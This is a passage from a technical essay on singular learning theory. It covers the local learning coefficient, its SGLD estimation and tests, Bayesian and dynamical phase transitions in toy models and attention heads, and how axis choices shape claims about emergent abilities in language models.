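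A low LLC means that a function is easy for a particular model to implement, which doesn't make the function simple in itself. Lau and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-parameter model,

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a large random lookup table. The model computes $f_1$ at $w = 1$. A small change in $w$ there changes the output in proportion, so the squared error is quadratic and the LLC is $1/2$. The model computes $f_2$ at $w = 0$, where the output changes only by a multiple of $w^8$. The squared error is then proportional to $w^{16}$, and the LLC is $1/16$. The lookup table has the lower LLC despite being far more complicated to describe. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, and suspect that in real networks the two kinds of complexity are closer, but they leave this as a conjecture.

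### Why not measure curvature?

An older way to describe a minimum is by its curvature. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, its trace is their sum, and its rank is the number of those directions with nonzero curvature. Researchers often call a minimum with small curvatures "flat".

Curvature can differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by $ab$ and has the loss $(ab - 6)^2$. The Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue at a minimum is $2(a^2 + b^2)$, which is 26 at $(2,3)$ and 74 at $(1,6)$. By this measure, the second minimum is almost three times as sharp as the first. The LLC is $1/2$ at both points, since each has one quadratic direction and one flat one.

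Lau and colleagues prove more generally that the LLC doesn't change under any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse and preserves the loss. Near the point, such a change stretches or compresses volumes by factors that lie between two positive constants, so it can alter the constant $c$ in the volume law but not the exponent. The proof wouldn't work for the volume at one fixed tolerance, which depends on the coordinates.

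The rank of the Hessian ignores the size of the curvatures, but it has a different weakness. A loss that grows like $w^4$ has zero second derivative at its minimum, exactly as if the parameter had no effect at all. The rank treats both directions as flat. The volume law distinguishes them, because the condition $w^4 < \epsilon$ confines the parameter to a range proportional to $\epsilon^{1/4}$. A quartic direction therefore adds $1/4$ to the LLC, a quadratic direction adds $1/2$, and an unused one adds nothing. With two parameters, this gives the following values at the origin:

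| Loss | Rank of the Hessian | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^4$ | 1 | 3/4 |
| $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ | 0 | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^4$ | 0 | 1/4 |

Hessian measures and the LLC can also disagree about real training runs. Hoogland and colleagues trained a second, smaller transformer on synthetic regression problems and used the estimated LLC to divide its training into stages. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. Because the boundaries came from the LLC curve, this comparison shows that the measures differ but not that the LLC is better.

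### Estimating the LLC

Computing an LLC exactly usually requires a *resolution of singularities*. This is a change of variables, not necessarily invertible, that turns the loss minus its minimum into a product of powers, $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$. If the change of variables scales volumes in proportion to $u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}$, then the LLC is the smallest of the numbers $(h_j + 1)/(2k_j)$ over all the coordinate patches needed to cover the point. The loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ is already a product, with $h_1 = h_2 = 0$, so its LLC is the smaller of $1/2$ and $1/4$, which is $1/4$. For the round bowl, substituting $w_1 = u_1$ and $w_2 = u_1 u_2$ gives $u_1^2(1 + u_2^2)$. The factor $1 + u_2^2$ is never zero, so it doesn't affect the LLC. Volumes scale in proportion to $u_1$, so the LLC is $(1+1)/2 = 1$, as before.

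Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that such a change of variables always exists, but finding one is rarely practical. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) present what they believe is the first algorithm that gives exact values for all two-parameter models with polynomial losses. Language models have millions or billions of parameters, so researchers must estimate the LLC by sampling.

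Lau and colleagues derive their estimator from a formula for the local free energy in which the LLC appears as a coefficient. For a network with parameters $w^*$, it is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[L_n(w)\right] - L_n(w^*)\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of training samples and $L_n$ is the average loss on them. The expectation is an average over random parameters $w$ near $w^*$, drawn with a probability density proportional to

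$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The first term in the exponent gives more weight to parameters with low loss, and the second to parameters close to $w^*$. Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second term and $\beta$ controls how much the loss matters. Lau and colleagues set $\beta$ to $1/\log n$. If $w^*$ is very degenerate, many nearby parameters have almost the same loss, so the average loss barely exceeds $L_n(w^*)$ and the estimate is low. With a million samples, $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so an average loss 0.01 above $L_n(w^*)$ gives an estimate of about 720.

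To draw the random parameters, Lau and colleagues use *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start at the checkpoint $w^*$.
2. Perturb the parameters by adding a small random number to each. In the same step, move them slightly downhill on the loss of a random batch of training data and pull them slightly back towards $w^*$.
3. Record the loss on the batch, and repeat the second step hundreds or thousands of times.
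4. Average the recorded losses, usually leaving out the early ones, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$.

Two short calculations confirm that the formula returns the right exponent. Ignore the pull towards $w^*$ and write $t$ for $n\beta$. If the loss is $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$, the sampling density is proportional to $\exp(-t\sum w_i^2)$, so each parameter follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(2t)$. The average loss is the sum of $d$ such variances, and the estimate is

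$$t \cdot \frac{d}{2t} = \frac{d}{2}.$$

A steeper bowl gives the same result. With the loss $100\,w^2$, the sampled values of $w$ are ten times closer to zero than with $w^2$, so the average loss is unchanged.

If the loss is $w^4$, integration by parts gives

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w^4 e^{-t w^4}\,dw = \frac{1}{4t}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t w^4}\,dw.$$

The average loss is therefore $1/(4t)$ and the estimate is $1/4$. Both answers agree with the volume law. Including the pull would lower them slightly, because it keeps the samples nearer the minimum.

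In a real network the agreement is only approximate. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) restates a theorem of Watanabe's that the estimator's bias vanishes as $n$ grows. The theorem assumes sampling from a bounded neighbourhood of the minimum, but in practice the pull towards $w^*$ replaces that boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this gives the same coefficient under suitable conditions on $\gamma$.

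### Tests against known values

*Deep linear networks* are the main test case for the estimator. Such a network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, with no nonlinear steps such as ReLU between them. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but its parameter space is highly degenerate, for the same reason the toy network $ab$'s is. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks at any depth.

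Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to about 100 million. The largest had up to 40 layers. They estimated the LLC of each network, and the estimates stayed close to the theoretical values from Aoyagi's formula across the whole range. The estimates were also accurate when the researchers trained the networks first and took the estimate where training stopped. This matters because nobody knows the exact minimum for a language model.

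The comparison had a flaw, which Lau and colleagues partly acknowledge. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the global minima, but they measured at randomly chosen ones and didn't expect the difference to be large. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the formula gives only a lower bound on the true LLC at a randomly chosen minimum, and they repeated the test at points whose LLC they could calculate exactly. They used networks with up to about 100 million parameters for the most degenerate minima and up to about 10,000 for more typical ones. With a suitable step size, every sampler they tried could match the true values on average at the most degenerate minima. They stress that no existing theory explains why this works, because the known convergence proofs for such samplers rest on assumptions that deep linear networks violate.

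Lau and colleagues ran two further checks on small ReLU networks. In one, SGLD gave about the same estimates as a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. In the other, they rescaled two adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude without changing the network's function. The estimated LLC stayed constant, as the theory requires, but they had to adjust the sampler's step sizes by hand to match the rescaling, so an unadjusted sampler might not do as well.

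For most networks, there is no known true LLC to compare an estimate with. Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with about 1.9 million parameters to recognise handwritten digits and estimated its LLC at around 1,000. Taken literally, this means the network has about 2,000 effective parameters, or 0.1% of the total. The estimate varied little over 80 training runs, but a stable estimate can still be biased. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend comparing estimates between similar networks rather than trusting the absolute numbers.

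They did this with ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all produced networks with lower estimated LLCs and higher test accuracy. Most of these networks had reached a training loss of essentially zero, so the estimates revealed a difference that the training loss didn't. The evidence for the estimator is therefore strong for deep linear networks and more indirect for other networks.

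Estimating the LLC in the middle of training raises a further problem, because the definition requires a local minimum and a network that is still improving isn't at one. One would expect the sampler to drift to parameters with lower loss, but Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by pulling the parameters back strongly enough toward the checkpoint. They call the theoretical explanation an open problem, and suggest that the estimate may be the LLC of a different loss surface that does have a critical point at the checkpoint. Mid-training estimates are therefore reproducible, but it is uncertain exactly what they measure.

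### A measurement without a task score

The estimator uses only a checkpoint, a sample of training data and the training loss, so replacing Exact String Match with the Brier score on a benchmark does not change the estimated LLC of any checkpoint. This is why the LLC is relevant to the metric-artifact critique.

The LLC still depends on the choice of text over which one averages the loss. For example, a direction in parameter space that affects only arithmetic is flat if the text contains no arithmetic.

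A score depends only on the outputs of one network, while the LLC also depends on the outputs of nearby networks in parameter space. Two networks can therefore give the same answer to every question and still have different LLCs. For example, the toy networks at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both output zero for every input, so they would get the same score on any metric, but one has an LLC of $1/4$ and the other an LLC of $1/2$.

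## Phase transitions in singular learning theory

An LLC describes a single point in parameter space, so it doesn't predict sudden changes on its own. Singular learning theory derives them from Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible parameters, rather than settling on one set, and updates it as data come in. The theory predicts that most of this probability can move from one region of parameter space to another over a fairly short range of sample sizes. The LLCs of the two regions help determine when this happens.

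### The local free energy

A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior* $\varphi(w)$, a probability density over parameters before any data. After $n$ samples it has a *posterior* density proportional to

$$\exp\left(-nL_n(w)\right)\varphi(w),$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on those samples. The posterior mass of a region depends on how well its best parameters fit the data, but also on how many nearby parameters fit almost as well. The volume law takes care of the second part. Suppose the best point in the region has loss $L^*$, and the volume of points with loss below $L^* + \epsilon$ is $c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$. If we leave out the prior and treat $L_n$ as equal to the population loss $L$, the region's mass is proportional to

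$$\int e^{-nL(w)}\,dw \approx e^{-nL^*}\int_0^\infty e^{-n\epsilon}\,c\lambda\,\epsilon^{\lambda-1}\,d\epsilon = c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,e^{-nL^*}\,n^{-\lambda}.$$

The gamma function $\Gamma(\lambda+1)$ doesn't depend on $n$. The *local free energy* is minus the logarithm of this mass:

$$F_n \approx nL^* + \lambda\log n + \text{constant}$$

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior mass. Watanabe proved a general version of the formula, which has an additional $\log\log n$ term when the multiplicity exceeds 1. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) includes that small term and the effect of the prior in the constant.

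The first term grows in proportion to $n$ and the second only with its logarithm. With little data, a simple region with a low LLC can therefore have the lowest free energy even if it fits badly. With enough data the better fit always wins. If region A is simple and region B is more complex but more accurate, they have equal free energy when

$$n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n + (c_B - c_A) = 0.$$

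The solution is the *critical sample size*, and the shift of posterior mass from A to B around it is a *Bayesian phase transition*. If B has both lower loss and lower LLC, and the constants are equal, no transition occurs, because B has the lower free energy at every sample size above 1.

### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a network small enough for them to calculate LLCs exactly. It is a version of the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022 to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. The network receives six numbers, compresses them to two, and tries to reconstruct the original six:

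$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

In each sample, only one of the six inputs is nonzero, with a value drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The matrix $W$ has six columns with two entries each, so one can draw them as six arrows in a plane. The vector $b$ adds a constant, or *bias*, to each output.

At several critical points of the loss (points where its slope is zero), the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. All six inputs have an arrow in the 6-gon, but only five do in the standard 5-gon, where the network outputs zero for the sixth. The 6-gon is more accurate, with a loss of 0.04819 compared with 0.06874 for the 5-gon.

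Each LLC here is half the number of independent directions in parameter space that change the loss. The network has 18 parameters. At the 6-gon, only rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions remain and the LLC is 8.5. At the 5-gon, the two entries of the unused arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7.

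To find the critical sample size one has to know what "loss" means in the formula. Chen and colleagues state a likelihood proportional to $\exp(-\frac{1}{2}\lVert x - f(x)\rVert^2)$, so the loss should be half the squared error. The losses they list are full squared errors, as one can confirm by recalculating the 5-gon's loss from its weights. With the half restored and the constants ignored, the two regions compare as follows:

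| Samples $n$ | Free energy of the 5-gon | Free energy of the 6-gon | Posterior share of the 6-gon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60.7 | 64.9 | 1.5% |
| 750 | 72.1 | 74.3 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 48% |
| 1,250 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 90% |
| 1,500 | 102.7 | 98.3 | 99% |

The shares treat these two regions as the only ones. The curves cross near $n = 1{,}010$.

Chen and colleagues compared their own prediction with samples from the posterior. For each sample size they generated ten datasets, ran a standard sampling algorithm on each, and sorted the sampled networks by the number of corners in their polygon. The 6-gon replaced the 5-gon between 600 and 700 samples. They had predicted 601, which looks like excellent agreement, but their calculation uses the full squared error and adds 2.75 to the 6-gon's free energy for the prior. The prediction depends heavily on both choices:

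| Loss in the formula | Constants | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Full squared error | Ignored | 445 |
| Full squared error | Prior only | 601 |
| Half the squared error | Ignored | 1,010 |
| Half the squared error | Prior only | 1,317 |

The formula works very well here if the sampler also left out the half, but it is off by a factor of about two if the sampler used the likelihood as stated. The prior term is approximate, because the 5-gon's unused bias can take any negative value and Chen and colleagues could give only a lower bound for the resulting penalty. They also assume that the prior is the main part of the constant. The experiment is good evidence that the posterior moves from the simple polygon to the complex one at several hundred samples, as the theory predicts, but weaker evidence that the formula can give the exact number.

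### How sudden is the jump?

At any finite sample size the transition is a fast but continuous crossover, although Chen and colleagues write that the posterior "jumps" from one region to another. In the first table, the 6-gon's share rises from 10% to 90% over about 500 samples (roughly 750 to 1,255), which is half the critical sample size. In Chen and colleagues' own version of the calculation, the same rise takes about 240 samples (roughly 480 to 720).

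A larger difference in complexity makes it sharper. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, so their logarithm has to rise by about 4.4. Near the critical size $n_{cr}$, with constants ignored, it rises by $(\lambda_B - \lambda_A)(\log n_{cr} - 1)/n_{cr}$ per sample. Therefore

$$\frac{\text{width}}{n_{cr}} \approx \frac{4.4}{(\lambda_B - \lambda_A)(\log n_{cr} - 1)}.$$

For the polygons, the LLCs differ by 1.5, and the formula gives a width of about one half. If they differed by 150 at the same critical size, the change would take about five samples. So a transition that involves many parameters could look instantaneous even though the mathematics is continuous.

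This resembles the metric-artifact critique in one respect. Both free energies change smoothly with $n$, and the steep curve appears when an exponential converts them into probabilities, much as raising a per-token probability to the fifth power produces a steep accuracy curve. But the posterior share is the proportion of sampled networks with a particular arrangement of weights, not a score that someone chose for the same set of outputs. A pentagon and a hexagon are different arrangements under any metric, although how common each one is changes gradually.

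### Falling loss, rising complexity

Gradient descent follows a single point through parameter space and doesn't compute a posterior. Chen and colleagues use a separate term, *dynamical transition*, for when a training run stays near one critical point for a while and then moves to another. On a loss curve this looks like a plateau, a sudden drop and another plateau.

Chen and colleagues trained the same six-input network on 1,000 examples with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), gradient descent on random batches. Most of the runs they describe individually started close to a square arrangement, because runs that start there tend to pass through several high-loss critical points early on. In one typical run, the network went through two versions of the square, which differ in their biases, and ended at the pentagon. The estimated LLC rose each time the loss fell, a pattern they call "opposing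 staircases". They then started 400 runs from parameters sampled from the posterior at $n = 100$ and again found plateaus at the losses of known critical points, with higher estimated LLCs at lower losses.

The ranking of these estimates is more reliable than their values. An LLC can't be negative, but the estimator returned negative numbers for the most degenerate arrangements unless the researchers adjusted its settings. They kept the settings fixed because they couldn't know in advance which arrangements a run would visit. Only a minority of the 30 random seeds produced a transition.

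The same polygons appear in both kinds of learning. Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of the toy-model study, explains that critical points of the loss dominate both the posterior and the path of training, but that the link between the two kinds of transition is not obvious. He and his colleagues propose a link, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, under which every dynamical transition in neural network training has a Bayesian transition between the same two regions.

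A dynamical transition lowers the loss, so if the constants are equal, the free energy formula gives a critical sample size only if the LLC rises. A training run that moved to lower loss and a lower LLC would therefore count against the hypothesis, unless the constants offset the drop in LLC. Chen and colleagues list eight dynamical transitions in the toy model, and the estimated LLC rose in all of them. After including the prior, they concluded that six probably have Bayesian antecedents. Antecedents for the other two would occur at such small sample sizes that slight errors in the LLC or the constants could eliminate them.

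Not every Bayesian transition appeared during training in their experiments. They never observed SGD moving from the pentagon to the hexagon, although this is the Bayesian transition they had verified most carefully. They suggest that the move may have a low probability per training step, and note that a Bayesian transition needn't have a dynamical counterpart if a high barrier separates the two regions.

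### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

The missing hexagon illustrates a general objection to applying the theory to real networks. The posterior assigns mass to a region regardless of whether SGD can reach it from its starting point, and SGD may stop in a region with almost no posterior mass. The free energy formula also describes what happens as the number of samples grows, which differs from training longer on a fixed dataset.

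Skalse (2023) makes the best-known criticism of the theory in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He notes that the theory models networks as Bayesian learners, but his main objections are that it does too little to describe which functions the parameters encode, and that its theorems concern the limit of infinite data. He concludes that the theory can't explain why networks do well on examples they haven't seen. In the discussion below the post, he adds that it will probably be useful for understanding phase shifts and training dynamics, so he doesn't oppose the claims that matter here.

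One commenter there thought the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling "much more important than many people realize". The commenter's example was *modular addition*, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a third. Networks that could learn a general method for this sometimes memorise the training examples instead, and the commenter saw no way to explain that without treating the two processes as very different. Skalse was less convinced. He replied that a memorised solution also has some posterior mass, so even a Bayesian sampler would sometimes land on it, and that the question is whether SGD finds it more often than the theory predicts. Checking this would be a good test of the objection, but nobody in the discussion cited a measurement.

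Replying to Skalse, Murfet wrote that he probably sees the gap as bigger than Skalse does, and that singular learning theory is "not yet a theory of deep learning". In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he told Filan that nobody has rigorously justified the step from Bayesian transitions to transitions in training. He treats that step as a source of predictions to test, and expects them to be most useful when training could settle on either of two similar solutions close together in parameter space. If the solutions are far apart, the outcome depends on the whole path of training, which is much harder to relate to the posterior.

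His second reply is that the LLC still describes the loss around a network's weights even if SGD doesn't resemble Bayesian sampling. This seems right, and it matters for the argument about emergent abilities, because a measured change in the LLC can be evidence that the neighbourhood of the network's parameters has changed, without relying on the free energy formula. The theory does need the formula to explain why such changes should be sudden and why loss and complexity should move in opposite directions.

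Murfet answers Skalse's point about infinite data by saying that only experiments can show whether the formula works at realistic sample sizes, and that it has worked surprisingly well at small ones. His example is the toy model, where how well the formula matches depends on the missing factor of one half. The blog post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the formula is exact given enough data, but warns that at finite sample sizes its errors may grow exponentially with something like the number of parameters, a concern about large networks that a network with 18 parameters can't settle.

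Two more recent works try to narrow the gap by considering SGD. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) starts from the noise that random batches add to each training step. If two nearby parameter settings differ in loss by less than this noise, the optimiser can't reliably progress from one to the other, so a region that isn't exactly flat can still behave as if it were degenerate. This would help answer the objection that real loss landscapes may not contain the perfect degeneracies of the theory, but the argument is informal.

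*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. It derives that, for reasonable training settings, SGD's long-run distribution within a local area is effectively a *tempered* posterior (one where the loss counts for more or less than usual) with a correction for how accessible each point is. The result holds only if such a steady distribution exists, and it concerns the end of training in one area, whereas a dynamical transition is a move from one area to another. The accessibility correction at least addresses the right problem, since Chen and colleagues suspect that a barrier or a low probability per step explains the missing hexagon.

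### How long does a transition take?

Even if a Bayesian transition underlies a dynamical one, we can't predict from the critical sample size how many training steps the network will need. Chemists use the *Arrhenius equation* for a similar problem. In this equation, the rate of a reaction falls exponentially with the energy barrier that the molecules must cross, divided by the temperature.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests an analogous rule for networks, hypothesising that the time between two states of a network depends exponentially on the difference in their free energies. Lakkapragada first tested this on *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. He trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked.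 For these, he estimated the LLC before and after grokking, calculated the change in free energy and plotted the logarithm of the waiting time against that change. The fitted line sloped downward, which he considers consistent with the hypothesis, but it explained little of the variation.

The second test used 60 toy models of superposition. This time the line sloped upward, but it sloped downward again when Lakkapragada used a cruder method to locate transitions on the loss curve. He calls this experiment inconclusive, which is fair, since a result that reverses with the detection method can't support either answer.

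The grokking result is hard to interpret as well. In the formula as printed, the logarithm of the time rises with the free energy difference if the effective temperature is positive, yet Lakkapragada counts a falling line as support. More importantly, the Arrhenius equation depends on the height of the barrier, not on the free energy difference between the start and the end. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can release a lot of energy by forming water, but at room temperature it can sit unchanged for years because the barrier is high. Lakkapragada didn't measure barriers, and he lists a method for estimating them as future work. So we don't yet have a tested rule for when a training run will make a transition that the theory allows.

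### Copy heads, abrupt and gradual

The toy model has no attention heads and processes no text. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) brings the Bayesian approach closer to language models with a theory of the *copy head*, also called the previous-token head, in the induction circuit.

They analyse a network with one layer and one attention head, whose task is to output the previous token at each position. They calculate the posterior over attention patterns instead of LLCs, and reduce each pattern to two numbers: how strongly the head attends to all positions equally, and how strongly it attends to the previous position. The negative logarithm of the posterior forms a landscape over these two numbers. This landscape plays the same role as the free energy because it accounts for how many weight settings produce each pattern.

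Whether copying appears abruptly depends on the type of attention the model uses. Ordinary transformers use *softmax attention*, which exponentiates the attention scores and scales them to add up to 1. *Linear attention* uses the scores directly.

With softmax attention, the head attends almost equally to every position until the training set contains about 300 sequences. It then switches to copying, and the loss drops sharply. Physicists call this a *first-order* transition, like boiling water. The landscape has two minima, one for nearly uniform attention and one for copying, and the copying minimum becomes the deeper one at the critical amount of data. The same kind of competition occurs between the pentagon and the hexagon.

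The formula for the landscape also suggests why there are two minima. For long sequences, the penalty from the prior rises steeply as soon as the head begins to favour the previous token, then levels off. Most of the improvement in fit comes later, once the preference is fairly strong. A weak preference is therefore worse than either no preference or a strong one.

With linear attention there are two changes, and both are continuous:

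- At first the head contributes nothing. Somewhere between about 20 and 100 sequences it begins to attend to all positions equally. This is a *second-order* transition, like the gradual appearance of magnetism in iron as it cools past a critical temperature. The landscape starts with a single minimum at zero attention, which becomes unstable, and the new minimum moves away from zero without a jump.
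- From around 300 to 400 sequences, attention shifts gradually from all positions to the previous one. Lavie and colleagues call this a *crossover* and not a phase transition, because the first change has already broken the symmetry of the landscape and there is no further break.

Softmax attention has no counterpart to the first change. Its scores must add up to 1, so the head can't give every position a score of zero, and uniform attention is available from the start.

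Lavie and colleagues tested these predictions with SGLD, which samples from the posterior, and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Both agreed closely with the theory, except that SGLD deviated temporarily near the crossover. This agreement is encouraging for the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training, but the comparison is somewhat selective. For linear attention, some Adam runs got stuck in a worse minimum, and the researchers report only the runs that reached the best one. For softmax attention, every run reached it.

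Like the abrupt loss curves of Barak's parity networks, the softmax result is a counterexample to the idea that every sudden improvement comes from a discontinuous score. The loss and the attention pattern change at the same amount of data. However, the drop appears when comparing networks trained on different amounts of data, not when following one network during training. The setting is also narrow, because the theory assumes very large embeddings and strong regularisation, the tokens are random, and the network gets the correct answer at every position. Lavie and colleagues acknowledge that a second layer might change the character of the transition.

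They argue that nothing observable gives warning of a first-order transition, so the onset of copying is "intrinsically unpredictable" from such observations. A second-order transition does give warning, because fluctuations grow as it approaches. However, their theory predicts the critical amount of data for softmax attention from sequence length and vocabulary size, and the predicted boundary matched their experiments as they varied both. Copying in this network is therefore sharp but still predictable for someone who knows the mechanism, even though it would surprise someone who watched only the loss.

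## Model size, sample size and training time

Comparing separate networks is different from following a single network as it changes. This difference limits Lavie and colleagues' result on copying, and it also affects the wider argument about emergent abilities. The metric-artifact critique, the Bayesian theory and the measurements on transformers all describe sudden change, but each describes it as a function of a different quantity.

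### Three horizontal axes

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines an ability in a way that makes the axis explicit. Take a sequence of models $M_s$, where $s$ can be size, training time or anything else that varies. The ability is the average score

$$A_s(u) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_u}\left[m(M_s, x, y)\right],$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ is its correct answer, $\mathcal{D}_u$ is the distribution of questions under a task condition $u$, and $m$ is a scoring rule with values between 0 and 1. Emergence is then a statement about a sequence of models and a chosen observable. Changing the models, the questions or the scoring rule gives a different statement, which may be false even if the original was true.

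The critique is about the scoring rule $m$, but the choice of questions can also mislead. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and a larger model's accuracy falls from 60% to 40% on the easy half but rises from 20% to 40% on the hard half. Total accuracy stays at 40%. If both halves improve in the next larger model, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although accuracy on the hard half was already rising.

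Zhao calls an observable an *emergence candidate* if every curve $A_s(u)$ is smooth but the curves approach a limit that changes sharply at some critical value of $u$. The Bayesian transition between two regions fits this description if the observable is the posterior share and the sample size is expressed as a fraction of the critical size. If the critical size is held fixed, the rise narrows towards a step as the difference in LLC grows. The critique's accuracy formula has no such limit, because longer answers only shift its curve along a logarithmic size axis. Being a candidate doesn't prove that a new mechanism has formed, as Zhao points out, but the comparison distinguishes two kinds of curve that look alike on a plot.

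The three bodies of work differ in what they vary, and also in what a single point on the curve is:

| | Metric-artifact critique | Singular learning theory | Measurements on transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Number of parameters | Number of samples | Training steps |
| One point on the curve | A separate trained network | A posterior over all parameters of one design | A checkpoint of one network |
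| Vertical axis | Benchmark score | Posterior mass of a region | Estimated LLC, loss, behaviour of attention heads |

An abrupt change within one training run therefore neither refutes nor confirms a claim about how performance changes with model size. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the induction circuit formed abruptly during training, but it formed early in every model with enough layers. Comparing only the finished multi-layer models would not show the circuit suddenly appearing at a particular size.

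Conversely, the model size at which an ability "emerges" depends partly on when training stops. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters acquires an ability at step 400,000, a model with 3 billion at step 200,000 and a model with 10 billion at step 90,000. If training stops at step 100,000, only the largest model has the ability, and the benchmark score jumps between 3 and 10 billion parameters. If training stops at step 250,000, the 3-billion model has it too, and the jump lies between 1 and 3 billion. The networks learn in the same way in both cases.

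Sample size and training time are easy to confuse. If a network never sees the same text twice, the number of training steps times the batch size equals the number of samples, so the two axes can have the same units. They still measure different things, because a checkpoint is a single setting of the network's weights, not a posterior distribution over them.

Using a result from one axis in an argument about another requires a rule for matching positions on the two axes. The rule could be based on pre-training loss, a fixed sequence of skills, or the probability that a training run succeeds.

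### Logarithmic and linear axes

Even on a single axis, how sudden a change looks depends on the spacing. Plots of emergent abilities usually have a logarithmic size axis, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same width. If $y$ is the score, its slope on such an axis is

$$\frac{dy}{d\log_{10} N} = \ln(10)\, N\, \frac{dy}{dN}.$$

The factor $N$ flattens the curve where models are small and steepens it where they are large. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition (about 1% at 6.7 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion) show how much this matters:

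| Range of sizes | Percentage points per billion parameters | Percentage points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 to 13 billion | 1.1 | 24 |
| 13 to 175 billion | 0.44 | 64 |

Progress speeds up after 13 billion parameters when model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis and slows down when it is plotted on a linear one. Both axes are valid. The logarithmic axis suits scaling laws because they are power laws, but someone who pays for each parameter may prefer the linear axis.

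The choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis also affects plots of training, because a logarithmic axis stretches early changes and compresses late ones. The window in which induction heads form, from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, takes up 1% of a linear axis in a run of 250 billion tokens, so the change looks almost vertical. On a logarithmic axis from 250 million to 250 billion tokens, the window takes up 10% of the width and the change looks more gradual. The second half of the run also takes up 10% of the logarithmic axis, compared with half of the linear one.

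This complicates the idea of an internal transition, because a change that is fast relative to the periods before and after it on one axis may not be fast on another. But the spacing doesn't affect whether a stretch is flat, whether a change is truly discontinuous, or whether two changes happen between the same checkpoints. It is therefore safer to claim that two changes coincide than that either is steep.

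*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for a transition in raw training steps. The researchers trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint, they had the model generate 30,000 characters, divided the output into windows of 21 words, and counted the correct words in each window, meaning those that also occur in the plays. If correct words occurred independently at random, these counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

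According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, the counts reorganised between about 230 and 250 on a linear axis ending at 600, and then became more regular than a Poisson distribution. Around the same time, the average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the fragments "y" and "yo" gave way to "you". The number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply, but the loss curves showed nothing unusual.

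A change that takes up 20 units out of 600 would also be narrow on a logarithmic axis, so the spacing can't explain it. But its width is uncertain. The number of different correct words grows fastest between 250 and 400, and the researchers describe the model at 300 as still approaching the transition. They also call the axis units both "epochs" and "steps", although an epoch is normally a full pass through the data and contains many steps.

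The larger problem is that the stated default for generating the text is greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next character. Greedy decoding is discontinuous in the same way as Multiple Choice Grade, because if "u" narrowly overtakes a space as the most probable character after "yo", the output changes from "yo" to "you" at once. The transition in the text could therefore come from smoothly changing probabilities, as the critique would predict. Plotting raw steps doesn't rule this out, although it does remove another possible artifact.

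### Loss as a common coordinate

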